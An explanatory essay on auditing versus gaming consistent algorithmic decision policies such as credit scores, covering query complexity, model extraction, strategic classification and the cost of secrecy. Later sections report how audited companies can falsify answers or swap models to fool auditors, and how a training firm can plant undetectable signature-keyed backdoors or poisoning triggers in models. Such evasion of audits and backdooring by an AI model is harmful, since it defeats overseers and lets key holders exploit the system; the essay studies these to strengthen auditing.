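# Consistent AI decision policies: can they be easy to audit and hard to game?

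## What a consistent decision policy is, and what it means to audit or game one

A decision policy is the rule or model that turns the facts of a case into a decision. For example, a lender might have 200 loan officers with different habits. One distrusts the self-employed, and another rarely asks about other debts. The lender replaces them all with one scoring model, which takes the facts from the application and the credit file, computes a score, and approves every loan whose score is high enough. Banks, tax agencies, employers and online platforms now use software for decisions of this kind. Moving from many deciders to one invites two claims: that outsiders can test the model far more thoroughly than they could test the officers, and that anyone who finds a way past the model can use it every time. Both claims depend on the model treating every case the same way, which raises the question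 of whether a policy can be easy to audit without also being easy to game.

The scoring model is a uniform policy, meaning that it decides every case, instead of many deciders with their own habits. It is also consistent, meaning that it gives the same decision for the same facts. The two properties usually go together, but not always. If the lender gave everyone just below the line a one-in-ten chance of a loan by random draw, the policy would still be uniform, but two identical applicants could get different decisions. If the lender refits the model every month, it is sure to be consistent only until the next refit.

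The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) point out in *The Algorithm Game* that loan officers follow rules too, some of them too instinctive to put into words. But the officers' rules vary, so an applicant's result depends on which officer handles the file and when. Officers may not even agree on what counts as a good loan. Bambauer and Zarsky think machines are more open to systematic gaming because they are more rigid.

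### Testing a policy, and finding a way past it

An audit is a systematic test of a decision policy by someone who did not build it. The tester submits individual cases, called queries, to see what the policy decides. A regulator might invent an applicant with an income of $48,000 and debts of $9,000, then submit her application twice, changing only the postcode. If the two answers differ, the postcode caused the difference. When two loan officers give different answers to the same pair of applications, the difference may come only from the officers.

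A regulator who works like this has black-box access, which means she sees only the model's decisions. With white-box access she can also read the code, the weights (the numbers that set how much each fact counts) or the data the lender used to build the model.

A loan broker can also submit queries. Because the policy is consistent, what the broker learns remains true over time and applies to every client. Bambauer and Zarsky list efforts to make probing harder among designers' usual defences. Such efforts also obstruct auditors unless the lender exempts them.

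The broker can look for the model's proxies and its cutoff. The lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that in advance, so the model relies on proxies. These are observable features, such as income or past payments, that stand in for what the decider cares about. The cutoff is the score at which the decision changes from no to yes. If it is 620, an applicant at 615 could gain a lot from five more points, while an applicant at 750 would gain nothing. Gaming a policy means changing the information that reaches it to get a better decision, without changing what the policy is meant to measure. A policy's exploitability is how much people can gain by learning it and gaming it.

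Suppose that ten of the 200 officers would overlook a certain kind of debt, and that 1,000 people with that debt apply for loans they cannot afford. If the lender assigns files to officers at random, about 50 of the applicants succeed. If one model decides every file, all 1,000 succeed when the model has the same gap, and none do when it doesn't. Switching to one model therefore doesn't necessarily produce more bad loans, but it makes the outcome all or nothing and gives applicants more to gain from looking for a gap.

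Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, make a similar point about scale and add that people can use judgement to adjust their criteria. An interviewer who notices that every candidate has started to wear a suit can stop giving credit for suits, whereas an unmodified model returns the same result for the same input, however many people have learned what it rewards.

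### Consistent, disclosed and shared

People who argue about algorithms often confuse consistency with two other properties, disclosure and sharing. A policy is disclosed if the decider tells the people being judged how it works, and secret if the decider doesn't. It is shared if many deciders use it. A policy can have any one of these three properties without the others.

The US Internal Revenue Service uses a scoring formula called DIF to help pick tax returns for inspection. Cofone and Strandburg report that the agency keeps both the formula and people's scores secret. The formula gives identical returns the same score, but it is neither disclosed nor shared. In the US diversity visa lottery, as Bambauer and Zarsky described it in 2018, anyone could know that the government drew winners at random from among a country's applicants, but two people with identical papers could get opposite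 results. A policy would be shared, but would neither be disclosed nor treat identical cases alike, if thirty lenders bought fraud screening from one vendor that kept its method secret and sent a random selection of applications to a human checker.

Real policies are often mixtures. The FICO score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation computes from Americans' credit records, is consistent and widely shared. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, cite the company's own figure of a 90 percent market share among top US lenders. The score is also partly disclosed, though much of the exact calculation remains hidden. Payment history accounts for 35 percent of the score, amounts owed for 30 percent, length of credit history for 15 percent, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10 percent each.

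Consistency lets people exploit a gap repeatedly once they have found it, disclosure can make the gap easier to find, and sharing a policy across lenders lets people use the same gap at each of them. A decider can change one of these properties without changing the others. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), for example, considers a decider that chooses at random between several classifiers, which are models that sort cases into groups such as yes and no. Applicants then do not know which classifier they have to game, and the best mixture is at least as accurate as the best single classifier. But decisions become less consistent, so the regulator's pair of applications is no longer conclusive by itself.

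### Gaming, improvement and fraud

Suppose two people want a loan next spring. One pays every bill on time for a year. The other shifts part of what she owes to a kind of loan that doesn't appear in her credit file. Both applicants' credit scores may rise, but only the first has become more likely to repay.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, put this difference into symbols. Each person has a score *x*, which the lender observes, and a true state *y*, which the lender does not. The state *y* is 1 if the person can repay and 0 if not. The lender approves everyone whose *x* reaches the cutoff. Manipulation, their word for gaming, and improvement both raise *x*, but manipulation leaves *y* unchanged, while improvement makes it 1. Cheating in an exam is manipulation, and studying for it is improvement. The lender cannot tell from a higher *x*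 which of the two occurred. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) builds on the same problem: some features reflect real improvement and others allow gaming, but the classifier receives only the reported values.

Borrowers commonly have debt that lenders cannot see. "Buy now, pay later" loans let shoppers split a purchase into instalments, and JPMorganChase's *Convenience or liquidity valve?* (2026) puts spending through them at $75 billion in 2023, up from roughly $2 billion in 2019. Many of these loans are not consistently reported to the credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America told Michigan Public (2025) that credit card lenders had been unable to see this debt when making decisions. The loans averaged only $142 in 2022, but one person can hold several at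 once from different companies. Fortune (2025) reported warnings of "phantom debt", and FICO has since introduced a score that takes the loans into account.

Most of this is probably not gaming, a word Bambauer and Zarsky use only for intentional attempts to change a proxy's result. Borrowers told Michigan Public that they liked the convenience and wanted to avoid card interest. The gap in the records still makes gaming possible, whether or not many people do it.

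Even deliberate behaviour can be hard to classify as gaming or improvement. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when would-be home buyers start using credit cards and paying them off, because the two doubt that this makes anyone a more responsible debtor. Cofone and Strandburg say that someone who pays her debts on time after learning that it helps her score is hardly gaming the system, since the habit probably does make her more creditworthy. Neither pair offers data, but a lender could collect some. If people who raised their scores from 600 to 660 later default as rarely as people who were at 660 all along, they improved, but if they default as often as those who stayed at 600, they gamed the score. A rate in between suggests some of each.

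Fraud means giving false facts, such as an invented employer. Bambauer and Zarsky treat false inputs as a kind of gaming, but keeping the two apart is useful in practice. A lender can catch an invented employer by checking with a third party. The applicant who moved her debt may have told no lies, so checking her statements would turn up nothing.

A proxy can stop working when enough people game it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, apply it to algorithms like those that allocate consumer credit. The statistician learns from past borrowers who had no reason to manipulate their data, then applies the resulting formula to new borrowers who do. Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's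 Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, worked through the case of a single lender and found that the estimates stay stable only for a feature that never predicted repayment. In their model, a lender that keeps its old formula will overrate borrowers who have inflated a feature that matters. But if every borrower inflates the feature by the same amount, the lender can lower all the scores to match and predict repayment as well as if nobody had manipulated anything.

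### When disclosure leads to harmful gaming

Companies and public agencies often cite gaming as their reason for secrecy. According to Cofone and Strandburg, a disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the proxy follows the real target loosely, people can change the proxy and find it worth the effort, and the change leads to a wrong decision. If any of these conditions is unmet, the threat of gaming is a poor argument against the disclosure.

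The third part also excludes some changes other than improvement. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of job applicants who change their names on an application to avoid a racial bias that the model learned from past hiring. This tricks the algorithm but makes the decision more accurate.

Income that the lender confirms with the employer meets none of the conditions for harmful gaming. It bears directly on whether someone can repay, it is hard to raise, and a person who raises it by finding a better job can afford a bigger loan. Cofone and Strandburg say that Canadian banks have been open since 2008 about how they assess mortgage risk. They say they see no gaming there, because borrowers cannot game features like income, employment and liquid assets, but they give no figures for this.

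Total debt is less clear-cut. It strongly affects whether people can repay, but the model uses the credit file, which may be incomplete. Paying off a card improves an applicant's ability to repay, but if she only moves the balance somewhere the file doesn't record, she may get a loan she can't repay. The harm depends on how much the lender discloses. Applicants can already guess that debt counts, so confirming it reveals little, but a list of the debts that never reach the file would help them hide what they owe.

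Bambauer and Zarsky describe financial technology firms that use phone location to assess credit risk, on the theory that where people go helps predict how they will behave. The connection is loose, and anyone can leave a phone at home before going to a casino, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. Few applicants would guess that location counts, so disclosure would also tell them something new. Of the three examples, this is the best case for secrecy, but Cofone and Strandburg would suggest finding a better proxy. In their example, a software company that screens candidates by the computer magazines they subscribe to could look at their grades in software engineering instead. It could then publish the criterion and benefit from the extra studying. They also warn that a decider with a weak proxy may talk about gaming to avoid admitting how weak the proxy is.

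Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket claims about disclosure and gaming are "over-blown", and that deciders can usually publish something useful, such as the list of features without the weights. Their article is a legal argument from examples and does not measure how often gaming happens, so it supports case-by-case scrutiny better than general reassurance. One of their arguments also looks weaker for a uniform policy. They expect complex models to resist gaming because an applicant would have to understand how the model combines many features and then change several of them together. That is a lot of work for one person, but a broker could work out which changes to make once and sell the result to thousands of clients, who would then only have to make them.

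Sometimes the decider itself sells the help, which Sax and Wang call "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". Their main example is myFICO, which charges $19.95 for a report based on one credit bureau, or $59.85 for all three. The report comes with a simulator that shows customers how 24 actions would be likely to affect their scores. They also discuss Tinder Concierge, a profile-coaching service that the dating app announced in 2020 but never launched in the form it had advertised. Companies cite gaming as a threat when they argue against transparency, but these services make it a way to earn money. Sax and Wang object that this gives the company a reason to keep its system obscure, lets people who can pay get ahead of people who cannot, and turns transparency from a democratic value into a product. They use "gaming" loosely, since a customer who learns from the report to stop missing payments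 has improved rather than gamed the system. Their objection about unequal access holds either way, because a company can disclose more of its policy to some of the people it judges than to others.

How much people game a policy and how much an audit of it can find are empirical questions. A mathematical model can prove what follows from assumptions about people's motives and how difficult gaming is for them, but it cannot show how difficult gaming is for a particular lender's applicants. A randomised experiment is more useful for this. Researchers can disclose the rule to some people and not to others to isolate the effect of disclosure, though the result holds only for those people and those stakes. An audit shows how a policy decides the cases the auditor submits, but much less about how real applicants have adapted to it. Lenders, tax agencies and platforms have records that cover real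 stakes over many years, but successful gaming is easy to miss in them, and a rise in defaults after a rule becomes known may be due to the economy.

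## How many questions it takes to audit a policy, and to learn it

An auditor and an adversary with black-box access both submit cases and read the decisions. The auditor does this to check whether the policy breaks a rule, and the adversary to learn what gets approved. The number of queries each needs depends partly on whether the policy is consistent.

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone whose score reaches a secret cutoff between 300 and 850, and a tester can submit an applicant with any score. She starts in the middle, at 575. If the model approves, the cutoff is 575 or lower, and if it refuses, the cutoff is higher. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries are enough to find the cutoff exactly.

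Suppose instead that loan officers decide, and that their personal cutoffs average 620 with a standard deviation of 40 points. Halving fails, because a refusal at 630 may only mean that the file reached a strict officer. The tester has to send applications to many officers and find the score that half of them approve. If each officer told her his exact cutoff, she would need (40/5)² = 64 of them to estimate the middle with a standard error of 5 points. A yes or no carries less information, so if the cutoffs follow a bell curve, she needs about π/2 times as many officers, or about 100. The result is also less useful to an applicant. A score of 620 guarantees a loan from a model with that cutoff, but half of the officers would refuse it, and an applicant needs about 686 to satisfy 95 percent of them.

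Consistency helps the auditor too. As with the postcode, a single pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex can prove that sex matters. If changing the sex would change the decision in 5 percent of cases, 59 random pairs give her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such case. With officers, she has to compare approval rates instead. If they approve 50 percent of men and 45 percent of otherwise identical women, she needs roughly 1,560 applications from each sex for an 80 percent chance of a result significant at the usual 5 percent level.

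Paired tests miss a model that ignores sex but relies on something that goes with it, such as part-time work. To catch that, the auditor compares the approval rates of real men and women. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts a limit on how far a random sample can mislead her. The chance that the approval rate among *n* random cases is off by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²). If she wants that chance to be no more than *δ*, she needs

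*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

For a margin of 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, this gives 3.69/0.0008, or about 4,600 cases per group. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The number doesn't depend on how many people apply, how complicated the model is, or how consistent the decisions are. An auditor could measure the overall approval rate of 200 officers just as well with 4,600 randomly assigned files.

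### Why auditors cannot test every case

In principle, an auditor could test a consistent policy by submitting every possible case, but this is practical only for very small policies. Thirty yes/no features combine in about a billion ways, and a model that takes a millisecond per case could decide them all in 12 days. With 60 features there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take over 36 million years. Real applications also contain incomes and dates, which can each take thousands of values.

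Most auditors therefore take samples, which estimate rates well but can easily miss rare faults. If an auditor checks 4,600 random cases and finds no fault, they can be 95 percent confident only that faults affect fewer than about one case in 1,500.

Formal verification can cover cases that nobody has submitted. It is a mathematical proof that no case in a given range breaks a rule, such as the rule that a higher income never turns a yes into a no when everything else stays the same. Verification software needs the model's weights, and it typically calculates limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the range and tries again.

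The number of splits can become unmanageable. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that deciding whether any case breaks the rule is hard even for networks with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) showed the same for deep networks only four units wide. In an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but computer scientists believe that no method always finds the answer quickly. Here the proposed answer is a case that breaks the rule. A single query can confirm such a case, but there may be no short way to show that none exists.

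These results describe the worst case, and software does verify many real networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the field an open problem. The competition's networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters, but the questions about the largest were narrow, such as whether small changes to certain pixels could alter how it classified a picture. For another test, the designers cut a modern type of image model down to two or three layers to make it manageable. A credit model with 30 inputs is small by these standards, so lenders could probably use verification long before anyone can verify a large language model.

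An auditor with white-box access can also read the model. This works well for a scorecard that adds up points for each feature, since she can see whether sex earns any points. It works poorly for a neural network with a million weights. She may also need more than the finished model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers developers who edit a model's parameters by hand, which an auditor could detect from the training data and code but not from queries. A developer can also train many models and keep the one it prefers. Even a complete refit from the same data and code would then reveal nothing wrong, and the auditor would need the developer to have registered its selection procedure in advance.

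### Choosing each query in light of the last

Random sampling uses many queries on cases whose decisions the auditor could have predicted. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies auditors who use each answer to choose the next query. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses and how applicants' features are distributed, and wants to estimate the gap in approval rates between two groups. If the model is linear, meaning it adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, she can halve the range for one feature at a time, much as the tester did with the score. With 30 features and a margin of 2 points, this method takes between 800 and 900 queries per group, compared with 4,600 for random sampling. Halving the margin adds about 50 more. The method requires each group's features to follow a bell curve and the company to answer queries about any combination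 of features, however odd. For a model with thousands of features, random sampling would do about as well at this margin.

By the end of such a search, the auditor has largely learned the model, because she knows how far each feature has to move to change the decision. An adversary could run the same search to build a working copy of the model from its answers, which researchers call model extraction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated it on commercial services from Amazon and BigML. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes extraction in the same terms as active auditing, with each query revealing more of the boundary between yes and no decisions.

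The number of queries needed to copy a model depends heavily on what its answers contain. If a standard statistical model with 30 features returns an exact probability, each answer is an equation with the same 31 unknowns, so 31 well-chosen queries can be enough. Copying a model from its decisions alone can take up to 100 times as many queries, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017). Explanations reduce the number of queries needed. *SoK* (2026) points out that for a linear model, a single explanation showing how strongly each feature affects the score reveals all the weights. A lender that publishes exact scores or detailed reasons makes its model easier to audit and to copy.

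Complex models are much harder to copy. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found that attackers without suitable data of their own needed on average more than 100 queries per example in the target's training set, or over five million for a model trained on 50,000 examples. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that the number of queries needed for a full copy is still unknown for many types of model.

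An audit can estimate a model's fairness without first reconstructing the model. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) does this, unlike Yan and Zhang's methods, which rely on reconstruction. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues audited language models used as classifiers. Their program trains two stand-in models that match the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. It then asks the audited model about the cases on which the two disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close.

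They first tried it on a hate speech detector that they had deliberately made worse at judging comments about marginalised groups. They measured how much better the detector ranked hateful comments above harmless ones for one group than for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting within 0.02 of the true gap took 144 queries on average, against 5,956 for a random sample balanced across groups. When GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's professions from their biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The advantage shrank when they accepted a looser margin of 0.05, with the biographies taking 148 queries against 212. A few hundred answers are far too few to copy a language model, so an audit of this kind can take many fewer queries than extraction for complex models, though a simple scorecard takes few queries either way.

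### Ruling out every fault, or finding one

An adversary often doesn't need to extract the whole policy. He needs only one change that gets his clients approved, whereas an auditor who certifies that the policy has no such gap must rule out every one. If a gap affects one case in 100,000, an auditor who samples at random needs about 300,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of finding it. An adversary can start from the clients he has and try only changes that they could make. If many people are looking, only one of them has to succeed and tell the rest.

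An auditor can also look for failures with adversarial queries. Hartmann and colleagues call this red teaming and distinguish it from auditing, which estimates how common a problem is. But a search that finds no failures proves little, so it is still difficult to show that something never happens. A few thousand queries are enough to show that approval rates differ by less than 2 points, and an adversary who finds a rare gap won't refute that claim.

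Even fairness audits become difficult when they must cover every subgroup. Ten yes/no characteristics define 59,048 groups if a group can combine any number of them, from "women" to "married women over 60 with a disability". *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. It also notes that ordinary machine learning often solves such problems in practice. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) has since extended active auditing to several groups at once.

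Auditors also have advantages over adversaries. A regulator can demand free queries, while a broker has to file applications that take time and leave a record. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* distinguishes the number of queries an attack requires from the number an attacker can make, and criticizes researchers for often confusing the two. A regulator can also ask for the lender's logs. Reviewing a million past decisions requires no queries, and those decisions include odd cases from real applicants that no auditor would have invented.

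The lender also knows who repaid. If borrowers with an unusual pattern in their files default far more often than their scores predict, the auditor has good reason to suspect that people are already exploiting a gap. The broker learns whether his own clients got their loans, and perhaps whether they repaid, but he cannot compare them with everyone else. If the regulator has the weights of a 30-feature scorecard, she can read in a minute what the broker would need hundreds of queries to learn.

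### When the audited company cheats

All these counts assume that the company answers honestly and keeps the same model. Yan and Zhang also consider a company that replaces its model after the audit. The new model has to repeat every answer from the audit, because the auditor can resubmit those cases and a changed answer would expose the switch, but the company can freely change the model's answers to other cases.

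Protecting an audit against this can take many more queries. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, a small, fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate the gap between two groups to within 25 points, however many kinds of applicant there are. To guarantee that the estimate will still hold after a switch, the auditor has to query about half of all the kinds of applicant in one group. Yan and Zhang describe an optimal strategy for choosing the queries, but prove that even estimating how many queries it needs is computationally intractable.

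Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a company's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions gives an auditor a better guarantee than random sampling. After an auditor has checked a tenth of each group, the company could switch to a new model that keeps those answers, and the gap between the groups could still lie anywhere in a range 1.8 wide, out of a possible 2 (from −1 to 1). In their experiments, linear models left a company little room for such a switch on the two larger of three datasets, while the most flexible models left almost the full range on two of the three. A simple model gives a company less room to change the gap after an audit, but it is also the kind that an adversary can copy with the fewest questions.

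In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much a larger audit helps. Suppose the audited model approves half of each of two groups of 10,000 people, so there is no gap in approval rates. If the auditor checks 1,000 cases, the company can still switch to a model with a gap of 90 percentage points by approving nearly everyone in one group and refusing nearly everyone in the other. This worst case assumes the company knows exactly whom the auditor checked and can give any answer to anyone else. The real models in their experiments left less room for manipulation. A few dozen new random cases would also reveal a switch this crude. The results are therefore a strong argument against certifying a model once and never checking it again, but a weaker one against auditing in general.

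A company can also lie during the audit if it can tell the auditor's queries from those of ordinary users. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study whether an auditor can detect the lies by comparing the answers with what she already knows about the task. They prove that she can't if the company knows what she knows, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. A private set of cases with known correct answers works better, since false answers tend to make the model look suspiciously inaccurate.

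They tested this with census data on employment and photographs of celebrities. Companies could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases reduced the gap a company could hide to zero in only one of the four settings, which was recognising smiles. Models are so accurate at that task that false answers stand out. On harder tasks, false answers can pass for a model's ordinary mistakes.

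Comparing the answers an auditor gets with what users see may help more than asking extra queries. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect falsification beyond a certain amount, however many queries she makes. When the auditor could check 127 of 750 answers against a second, imperfect source, she caught the manipulation 70 percent of the time.

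Auditors can also defend against manipulation by hiding their queries. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split evenly between two groups, a company can hide a gap one percentage point over the limit by changing two answers. They cite a Reuters report that Meta ran the same searches of its ad library as Japanese regulators and deleted the scam ads the regulators would have found. In the paper's protocol, the company has to decide a much larger set of cases, and cryptography lets the auditor retrieve the answers she wants without revealing which ones. The company then has to falsify answers across the whole set, which in the paper's calculations often roughly doubled the chance of catching it. The real benefit may be smaller, because its theorem gives a number of changes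 that is enough for the company to pass, and fewer might also be enough. The protection also disappears if the auditor colludes with the company, a case that *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

An honest company may be the victim of a backdoor in its own model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm adds a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right alteration.

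Goldwasser and colleagues show that someone can add such a backdoor to any model with digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a key can produce. The altered model behaves differently only when an application carries a valid signature, so anyone who buys the key can fully exploit the policy. An auditor with black-box access would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the altered model differs from the original, and no efficient method can do that under standard cryptographic assumptions. For certain simple kinds of neural network and related models, they prove that the backdoor would be undetectable even to an auditor who could inspect the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from.

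Some backdoors are easier to find. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only insert mislabelled examples into the training data. If those examples are enough to teach the model a secret trigger, an auditor with white-box access and the same number of labelled examples can learn the trigger with the same training method. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The auditor still has to obtain examples of the trigger in use, and the result doesn't apply to a firm that controls the weights or the random numbers.

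For those cases, Goldwasser and colleagues look for ways to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the firm trained the model correctly, but this only works if the bank knows which training method it wants. The bank could also train the model a little further, but they show that a signature-based backdoor can survive that. Or it could add random noise to each application before the model processes it. This disables the backdoor only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret alterations are, and it may make the model less accurate for everyone else.

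## Models of people who adapt to a decision rule

People who know how a lender decides still have to work out whether gaming its model is worth the effort. Strategic classification is the mathematical study of that choice and of how decision-makers can prepare for it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so a school could use it to choose students. But once parents know that the school counts books, they can buy large numbers of them without reading any.

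### A game in two moves

The decider moves first and commits to a classifier *f*, which gives any set of features either +1 (yes) or −1 (no). A person with features *x* sees *f* and can change her features to *u* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *u*). She chooses the *u* that maximises

*f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*).

The decider then classifies people by their changed features. Its score is the share of people who get the decision they deserved based on their original features, so in this model nobody becomes more deserving by changing.

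A yes is worth 2 more than a no, because it raises *f*(*u*) from −1 to +1. People therefore change their features only if they would otherwise get a no and can get a yes through a change that subtracts less than 2 from their payoff. If several changes would work, they choose the one that subtracts the least.

Suppose loan applicants have whole-number scores from 500 to 699, with ten applicants at each score, or 2,000 in all. The 1,000 with a true score of 600 or more will repay, and the rest won't. Each faked point costs just under 0.04, so an applicant will fake 50 points to get a loan, but not 51.

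If the lender publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone from 550 to 599 fakes enough points to reach it, and the lender makes 500 bad loans. If it publishes a cutoff of 650 instead, an applicant at 600 still fakes the 50 points needed, but an applicant at 599 would need 51 and gives up. The lender then approves exactly the people who will repay. The cutoff of 650 is a strategy-robust rule because the lender chose it to account for the gaming it would cause.

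Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a cutoff from past cases. For each possible cutoff, it calculates who could reach it and how many of the resulting decisions would be wrong, then picks the cutoff with the fewest errors. It also handles multiple features if the cost of a change depends only on how expensive the start and end points are, as with buying 50 more books. For more complicated costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule can be NP-hard. On spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the cost estimates were quite inaccurate. An experiment in Kenya has since tested a rule of this kind on real people.

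The lender needs a fair idea of how many points applicants will fake. If they would fake up to 70, a lender with a published cutoff of 650 accepts everyone with a real score of at least 580 and makes 200 bad loans. If they would fake only up to 30, the lender refuses 200 good applicants with real scores from 600 to 619.

### The burden on good applicants

Even when the lender sets the cutoff exactly right, the 500 applicants with true scores from 600 to 649 have to fake an average of 25.5 points to get a loan they already deserve. Faking those points uses up about half of what the loan is worth to them. The lender would not see this loss in its own figures, because its accuracy is perfect.

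*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) measures this harm as social burden, the average effort qualified people would need to be sure of a yes. In the loan example, it is 12.75 points, averaged over all 1,000 good applicants. With a published cutoff of 600, it is zero, but the lender makes 500 bad loans. If applicants know the rule and can all fake equally well, raising the cutoff from 600 toward 650 reduces bad loans but increases social burden.

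### When people have to guess the rule

A lender might train a robust rule and also keep it secret, hoping for double protection. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call such a lender an optimistic firm and show that its optimism is often misplaced. People who can't see the rule still try to learn it, for example by sharing experiences with friends who applied. In Germany, a crowdsourcing project collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau.

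If the lender uses the rule *f* and people respond to their guess *f̂*, the price of opacity is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

The first term is the lender's error rate when people respond to the guess, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means secrecy makes the lender less accurate.

Suppose the lender hides its cutoff of 650 and applicants guess that it is 640. Those with scores from 600 to 639 fake enough points to reach 640, which is still below the cutoff. Those with scores from 640 to 649 think they have already passed, so they do nothing. The lender refuses all 500 good applicants in both groups, and the price of opacity is 25 percentage points.

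The guess was wrong only about scores from 640 to 649, which 5 percent of applicants originally had. The damage is five times as large because applicants who fake their scores raise them only as far as they think they must, so they gather just above the cutoff they believe in, where the guess is wrong. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decisions change as a result the enlargement set.

The table shows how the same lender would do with other cutoffs and guesses.

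| Lender's cutoff | What applicants believe | Bad loans | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, published | 600 | 500 | 0 |
| 650, published | 650 | 0 | 0 |
| 650, secret | 640 | 0 | 500 |
| 650, secret | 660 | 0 | 100 |
| 650, secret | No idea, so nobody fakes | 0 | 500 |
| 600, secret | 590 | 0 | 0 |
| 600, secret | 610 | 400 | 0 |
| 600, secret | No idea, so nobody fakes | 0 | 0 |

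Secrecy is clearly better in the last row, where the lender makes no mistakes, good applicants pay nothing, and the price of opacity is minus 25 points. When applicants guess the cutoff ten points too low, a cutoff of 650 fails because it works only if good applicants know how far to raise their scores, but at a cutoff of 600 the same error prevents every bad loan. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on whether the lender has already raised its cutoff to allow for gaming.

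Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error rate. Secrecy changes the decision for everyone in the set, and each change either corrects a mistake the published rule would have made or turns a right decision into a wrong one. If the set is more than twice as large as the number of old mistakes, fewer than half of the changes can be corrections, so secrecy adds more mistakes than it removes. They also show that everyone in the set would be accepted under the published rule but is rejected under the secret one.

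They then simulated keeping the rule secret, using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. When each simulated applicant had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and about half of the qualified applicants were denied loans they would have got under the published rule. When each had seen 4,096 results, secrecy still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. One applicant would have passed without changing anything, but nearly all of her contacts had failed, so she guessed the rule wrongly, changed her features and lost the loan. Applicants with few contacts did worst.

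The test simulated applicants' behaviour and took the "right" decisions from Prosper's own risk scores, not from who repaid. It shows that the harm can be large with realistic data, but it doesn't measure how well a particular lender's applicants can guess its rule.

A lender that knew everyone would guess its cutoff ten points too low could keep a cutoff of 600 secret and make no mistakes. But a lender with a secret rule usually doesn't know what people believe. If it publishes the rule, it can at least predict what well-informed applicants will do.

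The lender with a secret cutoff of 600 also needs it to stay secret. As the previous section showed, ten queries are enough to find a fixed cutoff between 300 and 850. If a broker finds it and tells everyone, the lender again makes 500 bad loans. Hardt and colleagues make the same objection to secrecy, though they accept that a decider may sometimes need it to classify well.

### Secret rules that change over time

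Lenders revise their rules, and applicants may know last year's rules better than this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and can change the rule after each mistake. If the decision-maker publishes each new rule, people respond to it. Otherwise, they see only the earlier rules and respond to a weighted average of them.

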